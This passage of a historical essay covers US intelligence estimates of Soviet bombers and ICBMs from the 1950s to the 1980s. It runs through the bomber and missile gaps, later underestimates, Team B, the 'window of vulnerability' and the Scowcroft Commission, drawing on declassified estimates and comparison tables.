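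The agencies now forecast 100–200 heavy bombers and tankers for mid-1960. They still believed the Soviet Union could have 500 or 600 by mid-1963 if it wanted them, but thought 200–300 more likely. In 1956 they had based the forecast largely on judgments about Soviet needs and capacity, but now they gave much more weight to signs of what Soviet leaders had chosen to do.

The forecasts for mid-1960 do not all count the same aircraft:

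| Estimate | Forecast for mid-1960 | Aircraft counted |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-4-56 | About 800 | Heavy bombers |
| Special NIE 11-6-57, January 1957 | 800, plus about 150 tankers | Bombers and tankers listed separately |
| NIE 11-4-57, November 1957 | 400–600 | Heavy bombers and tankers together |
| NIE 11-4-58, December 1958 | 100–200 | Heavy bombers and tankers together |
| NIE 11-8-59 | 135 | Heavy bombers, with no separate figure for tankers |

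The January 1957 forecast was about 950 aircraft with tankers included, so the cut that November was larger than the fall from 800 to 400–600 suggests. The next cut, to 100–200, is easier to measure because both forecasts count the same types of aircraft. The last comparison, with the figure of 135, is harder to interpret because many Soviet tankers could also serve as bombers, and it isn't clear whether the 135 includes them.

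By the time of NIE 11-8-59, which the State Department later published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the services nearly agreed on how many heavy bombers the Soviet Union would have in 1960. The Air Force accepted 135 and the Army preferred 125. They still disagreed about later years, with the Air Force expecting 200 by mid-1963 and the Army 75. Their estimates of current production had also converged. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, reported in 1959 that most agencies thought the Soviet Union was building about one Bison a month, while the Air Force thought it was building two.

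The final cuts may have gone slightly too far. A later CIA paper, linked to a 1962 estimate, put the force of Bisons and Bears at about 170–200. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons, so at least 70 of the aircraft must have been Bears, more than analysts in 1958 thought had been built. Either Bear production had resumed or the analysts had missed some.

The agencies had underestimated the number of Soviet medium bombers. In January 1957 they expected the long-range force to have 700 Badgers in mid-1960, but by October 1958 they believed it already had about 950. Correcting the count of heavy bombers had removed the supposed Soviet lead, but the agencies judged in 1958 that the Soviet Union could still mount a large attack on the United States, though only by sending many medium bombers on one-way missions.

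### What the United States built

According to MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison*, the United States meanwhile built thousands of B-47 and B-52 bombers and hundreds of KC-135 tankers, partly to close the supposed gap. The 1955 display was only one cause. A presidential commission had called in 1948 for 120 more bombers than Truman thought advisable, and the B-47, a medium bomber, had entered service in 1953. Arms Control Wonk says the display intensified a campaign for higher production that was already under way.

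In his last State of the Union address, in January 1961, Eisenhower said that the bomber gap was "always a fiction". The Soviet Union did have Bison and Bear bombers, but it had never built the large fleet that the agencies forecast in 1956, while the United States had built a large one.

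## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. In late 1957, American intelligence agencies were cutting their forecasts of Soviet bombers and raising their forecasts of Soviet missiles. In 1958 they thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. In mid-1961 it had four ICBM launchers.

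### From one test to 500 missiles

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. A U-2 had found the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan three weeks earlier, and another U-2 photographed the range two days after the announcement. On 4 October Soviet engineers used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik.

The launch stunned the American public and press but not the government or its intelligence agencies, according to a CIA account republished by Leonard David (2017). The CIA has an obvious interest in that version, and the agencies' missile forecasts suggest that they too were surprised, at least by the August test. In October 1954 they expected a Soviet ICBM to be ready for series production in about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest. They moved the date to 1960–61 in December 1955 and kept it there in March 1957. In December 1957 they judged that the Soviet Union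 would probably have its first ICBMs in service between mid-1958 and mid-1959. A CIA briefing paper, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), attributes the change to the "impressive" Soviet tests.

The agencies had moved the date about two years earlier, partly because they were now predicting an easier milestone. They had first estimated when a missile would be ready for series production, and now estimated when up to ten prototypes would be at finished launch sites. A successful test was a good reason to expect the first missiles sooner, but the old date proved more accurate, as the Soviet Union still had only four launchers in mid-1960.

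The test was much weaker evidence of how many missiles would follow. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate dated 10 December, judged that the Soviets were giving the programme an extremely high priority, "if indeed it is not presently on a 'crash' basis". It estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after its first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. That put the 500th missile between mid-1960 and mid-1962. A footnote explained that the agencies had "arbitrarily defined" 500 missiles as a substantial capability.

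The next year they forecast the first ten missiles for 1959, 100 for 1960 and 500 for 1961, or 1962 at the latest, though they had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. Another footnote, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, described 100 and 500 as arbitrary numbers that showed what Soviet industry could do, not an estimate of what Soviet leaders wanted. In a chapter that the CIA study of the missile gap reprints, the journalist Fred Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence took its forecast of 500 bombers and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The footnotes don't show where the 500 came from, but they confirm that nobody had derived it from evidence about Soviet factories.

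When John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, summarised the main 1958 estimate for the White House, he reported that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, possibly in 1961. He kept the word "could" but left out the warning that the number was arbitrary. In 1957 the United States had planned to have 24 Atlas ICBMs ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Anyone who took 500 as a prediction and compared it with 65 would see a very large gap.

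### The Gaither report

Between Sputnik and the special estimate, a panel of outside experts warned President Eisenhower of danger in 1959–60. Their report, the Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), is dated 7 November and known as the Gaither report. The panel worried most about the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers. It concluded that a surprise missile attack could cripple SAC in those years, when the United States might not yet have a significant ICBM force. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976) ranked the report with NSC 68 for its influence on American strategic thinking.

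Both documents also compared the growth of Soviet forces with the readiness of American defences. On 30 September, days before Sputnik, an Air Force panel had made a similar forecast but expected Soviet missiles to reach that strength by 1963. The difference shows how far apart informed guesses were when nobody had seen a deployed missile. It isn't a revision, because different people made the two forecasts.

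### The missing tests

By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, realised that this was too few to fit the official forecast of 100 Soviet missiles ready in 1959 or 1960. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable, and building the bases took more time after that.

Lanphier concluded that the CIA was missing tests. He took his case to Stuart Symington, by then a senator and a leading critic of Eisenhower's defence policy, who brought him to see Allen Dulles at the CIA. An interagency committee searched for the extra tests and found none. Over the following months, Kaplan writes, Dulles and his staff came to accept that the count was right and the forecast was wrong. Lanphier was right that the two conflicted, but he had trusted the forecast, which had far less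 evidence behind it.

In December 1958, U.S. intelligence agencies admitted that Soviet missile progress had been slower than expected, yet they still forecast ten missiles in 1959 and possibly 500 by 1961 or 1962. In the same estimate they sharply cut their bomber forecast, for which they had better evidence because they could watch a factory.

The missile forecast changed because a prediction failed. The Hyland panel, a group of missile experts from industry and the armed forces, advised Dulles on the Soviet programme. When the panel met in November 1958, the Soviet Union had run ten ICBM tests, and the panel expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959. When it met again in late August, there had been only 15 more. The panel decided that the Soviet pace was "deliberate" and gave up the idea that the Soviet Union was running a crash programme.

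That inference was sound, though not overwhelming. If tests come at random around a steady average, a programme that averages 15 tests in the period is about ten times as likely to produce exactly 15 as one that averages 25, but only twice as likely as one that averages 20. The count was strong evidence against the middle of the panel's range but weak evidence against the bottom. The panel was right to give the count weight because it had written down its expectation beforehand, so nobody could decide afterwards that they had expected 15.

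The panel then drew a much shakier conclusion about numbers. It thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 400–500 missiles operational by late 1962, still close to the arbitrary 500. The panel had no doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM, the SS-6, because engineers were still testing it and there was no sign of a successor. But the SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed huge support facilities and burned a fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to build very few and wait for a better missile. Slow testing was consistent with either a gradual build-up or almost none, but the panel considered only a gradual build-up.

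### The 1961 window

The agencies included the panel's view of the Soviet pace in NIE 11-8-59, which the US Intelligence Board approved on 9 February 1960. The agencies judged that in 1961 the Soviet Union would have its "most favorable opportunity" to gain a decided advantage over the United States by deploying ICBMs quickly.

The window opened in 1961 because of how fast the Soviet Union could build ICBMs. The agencies assumed that it had its first ten by 1 January 1960 and would have 35 on launchers by the middle of the year, too few to destroy much of the American nuclear force before it could take off. When the window closed depended on what the United States was building. In 1961 most of the important targets would still be soft, meaning that a nearby nuclear explosion would wreck them. After that, the Air Force planned to open growing numbers of hardened missile sites, which can survive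 anything but a very close hit. Bombers kept in the air and submarines at sea would also be safe from ICBMs, which can hit only targets whose positions are known in advance.

In an advance copy of the conclusions, published by the State Department, the agencies put the number of missiles needed on launchers in mid-1961 at 400–500. With that many, the Soviet Union could be very confident of severely damaging SAC's bomber bases and the unhardened missile sites. By February the agencies had updated their view of the missile's performance, and they gave separate figures for the best and worst missile that the evidence allowed:

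| Targets in mid-1961 | Launchers needed, best missile | Launchers needed, worst missile |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber bases, unhardened missile sites and command posts | 225 | 470 |
| The above, plus hardened and partly hardened missile sites and naval bases | 480 | 1,340 |

For January 1960, the best missile had a 75% chance of completing its flight, and half of the missiles that completed it would land within three nautical miles of the target. The worst missile had a 55% chance, and half would land within five miles. These differences mattered as much as the number of missiles. The agencies calculated that 200 of the best missiles would give 95% assurance of severe damage to the bomber bases, while 200 of the worst would give 70%.

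The calculations behind the window also assumed complete surprise and that every missile would launch within minutes of its planned time, conditions an attacker could not count on. Even then, Soviet leaders would have to expect retaliation from American bombers already in the air, aircraft carriers, submarines, and whatever else survived. The agencies doubted that the Soviet Union would try to build 480 launchers by mid-1961, because that would take a crash programme and might provoke the United States into keeping more bombers airborne. They did not predict an attack in 1961. Their 1958 missile estimate had repeated an earlier judgment that the Soviet Union was not preparing for general war at any particular date, a departure from the forecasts of 1950.

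In July 1960 a paper on continental defence from the Executive Office of the President repeated, almost word for word, the agencies' forecast that the Soviet ICBM force would gravely threaten American cities by the end of 1960 and SAC bomber bases by 1961. The paper kept the dates but omitted the agencies' warning that the threat to the bases depended on the missile's performance and on surprise.

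### The forecasts and the launchers

The agencies forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would have on launchers each year, and the Air Force added figures of its own. The CIA later worked out how many launchers there had really been:

| Missiles on launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
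| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The low end of the range for mid-1961 was based on the assumption that one large factory was assembling the missiles, and the high end on the assumption that there were two. The Army and Navy favoured the low end, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force favoured the high end. No agency thought more than 200 missiles were likely.

So the Air Force hardly disagreed with the others about the supposed year of greatest danger, but it did disagree about what would come next. As in the dispute over bombers, the disagreement depended on a guess about what Soviet leaders wanted. The majority thought they wanted enough missiles to deter an American attack, or to strike first if they believed one was coming, and that they would slow production after reaching about 200 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh,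 thought they wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building fast.

Every agency's forecast for mid-1961 was too high by a factor of at least 35. The error shrank in later years, to a factor of about four or five for the majority's mid-1963 forecast, because the Soviet Union had begun to build. It reached roughly the number of launchers forecast for mid-1960 two years late, and after that it built more slowly than the agencies had expected. A forecaster who was right about the Soviet Union's eventual growth but wrong about when it would start would have made the same kind of mistake about 1961, which was the year that mattered because the window was so short.

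### "Could" and "would"

In early 1959 Neil McElroy, then secretary of defence, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. Gates explained that the agencies now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. A week later, on 29 January, Dulles defended the new figures at a closed Senate hearing. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, wanted to know why the agencies had changed the "yardstick".

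Dulles answered that the estimate had changed not only because the agencies were using a new measure, but also because they had more evidence about Soviet decisions. Both men had a point. The 1958 figure of 500 missiles was an estimate of what Soviet industry could produce, whereas the figure of 140–200 launchers was a forecast of what it probably would produce, so the drop was only partly a revision. But the low number of tests was new evidence, and it would have justified a cut even if the forecasters had still been estimating what Soviet industry could produce.

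There are good arguments for each method. An estimate of capacity avoids guessing at a country's intentions, which can change faster than it can build factories. The agencies also had no source close to Soviet leaders who could explain their plans. But capacity is a poor guide to what will happen, because a large industrial country could build far more of almost any weapon than it ever does. Readers outside the office that produced the estimate also tend to mistake it for a forecast of what the country will build.

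In June 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50–100 launchers. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, proposed a compromise in a dissent printed in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). He wanted the estimate to include both the probable force, which he put at 75–125 launchers, and the largest force the Soviet Union could have, which he put at 200. He argued, fairly, that someone who saw only the range of 50–100 could not tell whether the agencies had ruled out 200 or merely thought it unlikely. Hilsman added that 200 launchers were definitely less likely than 100. This was closer to a probability than most of these estimates came, but he did not give a numerical probability either.

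Some of the people who relied on the forecasts didn't know there was a dispute. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending NIEs to contractors, including RAND, the research organisation that advised the Air Force on nuclear strategy. RAND's analysts then got their figures from the Air Force. They tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviet Union would attack with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought this was generous. According to Kaplan, they didn't know that some agencies were forecasting 50.

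### The missing sites

The hearing angered Dulles, and he ordered the agencies to go through the evidence again. By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might be putting ICBMs, many of them from a list that the Air Force had kept largely to itself. The group confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. It rated none of the others as probable, four as possible, and twelve as undetermined, and it marked the rest as doubtful or ruled them out.

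The Air Force said the other agencies were missing the evidence. Intelligence officers at SAC went further, claiming in briefings that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The basic claim was reasonable enough, because U-2s had never photographed large parts of the country and Soviet secrecy was extreme.

Hiding a missile is much easier than hiding the work of deploying hundreds of them. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, used American experience to estimate that a Soviet force of 500 would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as half a million, and numerous factories. The analysts had found no trace of activity on that scale. This was useful evidence even without photographs, because a large programme ought to have left many kinds of traces.

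The U-2 flights ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers. He had been on his way to photograph several suspected sites, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia, both of which turned out to be real. In the next main estimate, issued that August, the agencies could not agree on a single forecast and instead printed three programmes on a chart, with 36 dissenting footnotes. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* records that they had re-examined all the available evidence since February. The exercise had mostly driven them further apart, as their successive forecasts for mid-1961 show:

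| Date of estimate | Majority or CIA | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Near 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |

The figures for August 1960 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which a CIA official received while the agencies were preparing the June estimate. In six months the Army and Navy had cut their forecast by almost two-thirds, while the Air Force had raised its own. All three services had access to much the same evidence, and hardly any of it was positive.

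In June 1961 the agencies still could not confirm any launch site outside the test range. They admitted that they could not tell whether their coverage was too limited to find the sites or there were few sites to find. They estimated 50–100 launchers at 10–15 launch complexes anyway, based on their sense of the programme's pace and a judgment about how much they had probably missed.

The Army and Navy thought the Soviet Union had few ICBMs for American intelligence to miss. The SS-6 was about twice the size of the Atlas and depended on railways, so its bases would require major construction that American intelligence should have noticed. In earlier missile programmes, Soviet engineers had also built a trial version of the launch site at the test range before or while they built the real ones. No trial site for the ICBM appeared at Tyuratam until 1960. Both services had a reason to prefer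 low estimates, since they competed with the Air Force for money, but they had also specified what a large deployment should look like and found no sign of one.

The Air Force thought it had good evidence of deployment in at least six areas and was considering about 20 more. It conceded that some of these might prove mistaken, but said that "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". Eliminating a suspected site would therefore not lower the estimate. The Air Force was right that the Soviet Union had unconfirmed launchers, but by reasoning this way it could not have discovered that there were very few.

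### From June to September 1961

The Corona satellites could photograph the regions the U-2 had missed. The first usable pictures, taken in August 1960, contained no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs. In December a second successful mission photographed Plesetsk, but the images were much less sharp than the U-2's, and analysts did not firmly identify the site as an SS-6 base until 1962.

Partial coverage that reveals no bases can be strong evidence against a large force. If satellites photograph a random half of the possible locations and analysts recognise every base they see, ten separate complexes will all escape notice only about once in a thousand times. If analysts recognise only half of the bases in the pictures, the chance rises to about 6%. A single complex will escape half the time even when the analysts make no mistakes. The agencies therefore needed interpretable pictures of nearly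 every plausible site to show that the Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers. They also could not treat the locations as independent, because the Air Force expected several complexes to share an area, and one unphotographed region might contain many of them.

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, gave analysts a reason to believe that the missile sites weren't there. In April 1961, he told British and American officers that the missile gap was a hoax. He reported that Nikita Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a tremendous ICBM force, but that it was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. The CIA circulated his report on 16 May, three weeks before the agencies approved their June estimate of 50–100 launchers. Few analysts were prepared to cut the estimate drastically on one man's word, which was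 sensible, since he could have been misinformed or lying.

The photographs then began to support him. Pictures taken in June and July showed two ICBM complexes, and wider coverage showed that other suspected sites either were not ICBM bases or were still in early construction. Analysts also knew by then that the Soviet Union was testing two new missiles. One, the SS-7, was smaller than the SS-6 and used fuel that crews could store in the missile. This explained why the Soviet Union had not deployed the SS-6 in large numbers, and why it would soon start building in earnest.

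In early September the Hyland panel met again and concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 operational launch pads, although it might have as many as 50 in use or under construction. On 21 September the agencies put the force at 10–25 launchers and did not expect it to grow much in the following months. The Air Force dissented, expecting the Soviet Union to deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap until the new missiles were ready. The midpoint of the agencies' range had fallen by about three-quarters since June, from 75 to 17.5. Much better evidence led to this large revision, but the new estimate was still too high.

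The agencies had expected 1961 to be the Soviet Union's best opportunity. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of that September, the Soviet ICBM force still gravely threatened a number of American cities but was "only a limited threat" to nuclear forces based in the United States. The United States already had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union. According to the CIA study, that lead probably began as early as 1959, the first year of the Gaither panel's danger window.

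## Underestimates in the 1960s and the "window of vulnerability"

In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union went on to build. He found that the forecasts had mostly been too low, in contrast to the overestimates behind the bomber and missile gaps. He was attacking a popular theory of the arms race, in which the United States overestimated its rival, built too much and provoked the rival into building more. According to Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, Wohlstetter thought the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed.

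### Five forecasts that were too low

The National Intelligence Estimates support Wohlstetter on ICBMs. These are some of the agencies' forecasts from the years after the 1961 correction, with the later totals that Garthoff gives:

| Year of estimate | Date forecast | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
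| 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

In every case the Soviet Union built more than the top of the forecast range. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, expected only 600–900 launchers in mid-1970. Some of the Soviet missiles had targets in Europe and Asia, but even without those, the 1970 and 1975 totals would be about 1,290, well above the forecasts.

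The agencies explained their reasoning in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). They thought 400 launchers, many in hardened silos, would give Soviet leaders a credible deterrent, and 700 would also put them in a somewhat better position to strike first if a Western attack seemed unavoidable. The agencies saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted to match the United States in numbers, and they expected missile defences, the space programme and the civilian economy to compete for the money. In the 1950s they had inferred a huge bomber force from what they thought Soviet leaders needed. They now used the same method but assumed a much smaller need, even though the United States, which also said it wanted a deterrent, was building more than 1,000 ICBMs.

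Forecasts for the next year or two were much better, because satellites could photograph silos under construction. A forecast for six years ahead depended on silos not yet started and perhaps on decisions not yet made. The agencies also underreacted to the construction they did see. Between 1964 and 1965 they raised their forecast for mid-1970 by 100 launchers, when they needed to raise it by about 800.

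Which forecast was worse depends on whether the error is measured as a ratio or in number of launchers. In 1964 the middle of the agencies' range was too low by a factor of 2.5, or more than 800 launchers. The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 had been too high by a factor of at least 35, but by fewer than 200 launchers.

The main objection to Wohlstetter's argument is that he chose a series of estimates that were too low. If he had started in 1957, he would have included the missile gap. If he had counted missile defences, he would have found an overestimate in the same decade. In the late 1960s the agencies thought the Soviet Union might deploy as many as 7,000 launchers for anti-missile interceptors, but a treaty eventually limited it to 100, all around Moscow. Other series support his argument. In 1960 the agencies expected 250 launchers for Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles,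 and by 1964 there were 709. The record as a whole doesn't show that American estimators always exaggerated or always underestimated.

### Team B

The low forecasts damaged confidence in the agencies just as the Soviet missile force was overtaking the American one in numbers. In February 1976 the CIA reviewed its own record. According to the review, which Garthoff reprints, the estimates of the 1960s had failed to convey how determined the Soviet Union was to build a large force. The reviewers thought analysts had underestimated the political, institutional and military pressures to keep building.

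Several members of a presidential advisory board on intelligence thought the newer estimates still understated the Soviet threat. They proposed that a panel of outside critics see the same secret evidence and write a competing estimate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The panel became known as Team B. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, led its work on Soviet objectives, and smaller teams studied missile accuracy and air defences. Paul Nitze, who had overseen the drafting of NSC 68, was one of its advisers. He also helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned for higher military spending and against détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union.

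Garthoff compares Team B's judgments with what happened:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire medium bombers in 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| Mobile missile defences | The Soviet Union would field them | It did not |
| SS-20 intermediate-range missiles | Possible conversion to ICBMs was a "serious concern" | No conversions |
| Strategic forces and the economy | Civilian needs were unlikely to restrain the build-up | Growth in military spending had already slowed |
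| Soviet expectations by 1986 | Leaders might well expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly | Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking disarmament |

The CIA made the same error on spending. It thought Soviet military spending was growing by 4–5% a year, and its analysts did not conclude until 1982 that the rate since 1976 had been about 2%, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. The last row of the table is also hard to score, because "may well expect" is not a probability and describes what Soviet leaders would believe. Garthoff was not a neutral judge, since he had publicly criticised such readings of Soviet intentions in the 1970s, but his views don't affect the number of Backfires.

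Team B's method had a more basic fault. American intelligence had found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B treated that lack of evidence as ominous. The Air Force had reasoned similarly in 1961, when it said that any suspected missile site it had to give up would be replaced by another. Team B was right that the agencies had missed one build-up, but that did not make a lack of evidence a sign of another.

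### Two warheads for every silo

Proponents of the "window of vulnerability" believed that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American ICBMs in their silos, some years before the United States could field new missiles. The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, made this seem possible because it allows one missile to release several warheads at separate targets. The United States had MIRVs on its missiles by 1970, and the Soviet Union followed about five years later.

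The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 older Titans in silos. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 2,108 warheads. If every missile carried one warhead, the attacker would use two missiles for each one it could destroy. But the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, so 211 of them, about 15% of the Soviet force of 1,400 missiles, would be enough. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) quotes a common claim from the late 1970s that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own.

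The Soviet Union did acquire the warheads. It had 308 SS-18s in 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power*. Soviet records that Podvig found in an archive at Stanford show that 172 of them were the improved ten-warhead version that year, and 226 were in 1982.

Whether those warheads could destroy the silos depended mostly on accuracy. Analysts measure it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. A simple formula gives the chance that one warhead destroys a silo:

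chance = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Here R is how close the warhead has to land. If R equals the CEP, the chance is 50%. In 1981 the American agencies estimated that two warheads would give the Soviet Union a 75–80% chance of destroying a Minuteman silo. They put the CEP of the newest Soviet missiles at 220–280 metres. Those figures are roughly consistent with an R of 250 metres, which the table below uses throughout. It ignores failed launches and differences in explosive power, so it is only a rough guide:

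| CEP | Source of the figure | Chance with one warhead | Chance with two | Minutemen left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m | Soviet records, first SS-18s | 8% | 16% | 840 |
| 470 m | American estimate, 1974 | 18% | 32% | 680 |
| 400 m | American estimates after 1976 | 24% | 42% | 580 |
| 370 m | Soviet records, improved SS-18 | 27% | 47% | 530 |
| 250 m | Middle of the later American estimate | 50% | 75% | 250 |

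Podvig and Garthoff disagree about how much Team B contributed to the alarm. Podvig notes that the agencies revised their accuracy estimate from 470 to 400 metres after Team B challenged them. Garthoff attributes the higher accuracy estimates to missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which seemed to go better than analysts expected. Both can be right, because there were two revisions, though from the table the one after the tests appears to have done far more to create the window.

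In 1974 the agencies forecast that a new generation of Soviet missiles, accurate to about 280 metres, would arrive in the early 1980s. When the Soviet Union began testing improved missiles in October 1977, analysts apparently thought the new generation had arrived early and assumed the missiles were that accurate. But they were existing missiles with upgrades, mainly to the guidance system and the stage that releases the warheads. Soviet planners put their accuracy at 350–400 metres. The true figure may have been worse, because the test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres and the American silos were 8,000–9,000 kilometres away.

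The tests were a surprise and gave the agencies good reason to expect better accuracy. Their mistake was to use a number from the old forecast for what the tests had not established. If they had kept their previous figure of 400 metres, they would have been close to the improved missiles' true accuracy.

### From the early 1980s to the early 1990s

The agencies revised the date at which they expected a serious threat to Minuteman several times, as Garthoff reports:

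| Estimate | Expected threat to Minuteman |
|---|---|
| 1973 | By 1982 |
| Late 1974 | 1981–85 |
| 1978 | 1980–81 |
| 1984–85 | Early 1990s |

The first three dates are close together, but the alarm grew considerably. By 1978 the agencies projected that only about 17 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a 1988 attack with two warheads aimed at each silo.

Proponents expected the window to close in the mid to late 1980s because the United States planned to field the MX then, a large new ICBM accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. The wider build-up included Trident submarines and missiles, the B-1B bomber and cruise missiles, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

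Critics of SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, knew that the United States also had submarines and bombers, but they argued that once its ICBMs were gone, it would have nothing left that could promptly destroy the remaining Soviet missiles in their silos. The president could attack Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union could then destroy American ones. Soviet leaders might therefore expect him not to retaliate, and might take more risks in a crisis even if they never launched an attack. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) recounts that Henry Kissinger suggested in 1974 that nuclear superiority was meaningless, but was worried about Soviet superiority by 1979.

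This argument was weakest in assuming that a president whose silos had been destroyed would not respond. In 1980 the agencies estimated that the surviving American forces could still destroy more than 70% of Soviet economic value. To exploit the window, Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country on an untested attack with more than 2,000 warheads and trust the president not to retaliate. They might have hoped for smaller political gains without attacking, but a calculation about silos could not show how likely that was.

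### The Scowcroft Commission

In January 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, to decide what to do about American ICBMs. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) consulted more than 200 technical experts and reported in April. It concluded that the vulnerability of the silos could not be judged in isolation, because the United States had built submarines, bombers and ICBMs so that a threat to one would not disarm it. A Soviet attack on both the bombers and the silos would also be hard to time. If Soviet warheads reached the bomber bases and the silos together, many of the bombers would have time to take off. If Soviet submarines hit the bomber bases first, the president would have proof of an attack before the Soviet ICBMs arrived.

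The commission reached this conclusion while still using the high estimates of Soviet accuracy. It accepted that the silos were in danger but denied that this left the country open to a disarming attack. The agencies had said much the same in their 1973 estimate, so the commission did not need new intelligence to reach it. In the words of a July 1983 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the commission had "broadened the question" from the silos to the whole American force.

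The commission then recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, and Reagan endorsed the plan on 19 April, according to the State Department. If the silos were the problem, this plan made it worse, because each MX carried ten warheads and a Soviet attacker could now hope to destroy all ten by using two. The commission also proposed a small single-warhead missile for the early 1990s, which would reverse the attacker's advantage. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983) singled out this proposal for praise, provided the missiles could survive an attack.

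The case for the MX no longer depended on the window of vulnerability. In the White House's *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile*, Reagan argued that the missile was essential to arms control and that cancelling it would signal a lack of American resolve. Neither argument implied a particular period of danger.

### Did the window close, move or never exist?

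The window had not opened by the mid-1980s, so American programmes could not have closed it then. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. Soviet leaders decided only in 1983 to develop missiles accurate to about 220 metres, and these entered service in 1988. In December 1988 the CIA judged that the silo-based missiles the Soviet Union had begun to deploy that year would improve its ability to hit hardened targets quickly. The agencies' last revised estimate, the early 1990s, was therefore about right.

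Podvig goes further and concludes that the window did not exist and that the Soviet force could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman missiles. That is hard to reconcile with his figure for 1991, but it holds for the years when Americans were worried. The threat to the silos came about ten years later than they feared. As a forecast of when war or Soviet blackmail was most likely, the window was wrongly defined from the start, because Soviet leaders would have had to consider more than whether the silos would survive.

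Soviet leaders also had fears. American agencies estimated in 1978 that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike, but Podvig puts the number in 1979 at about 300, partly because Soviet silos were much weaker than the agencies believed. Almost all the former Soviet officials interviewed for a Pentagon study after the Cold War said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for a surprise Western attack, and its alarm peaked in late 1983. The early 1980s may have been unusually dangerous after all, but because Soviet leaders felt vulnerable rather than strong.

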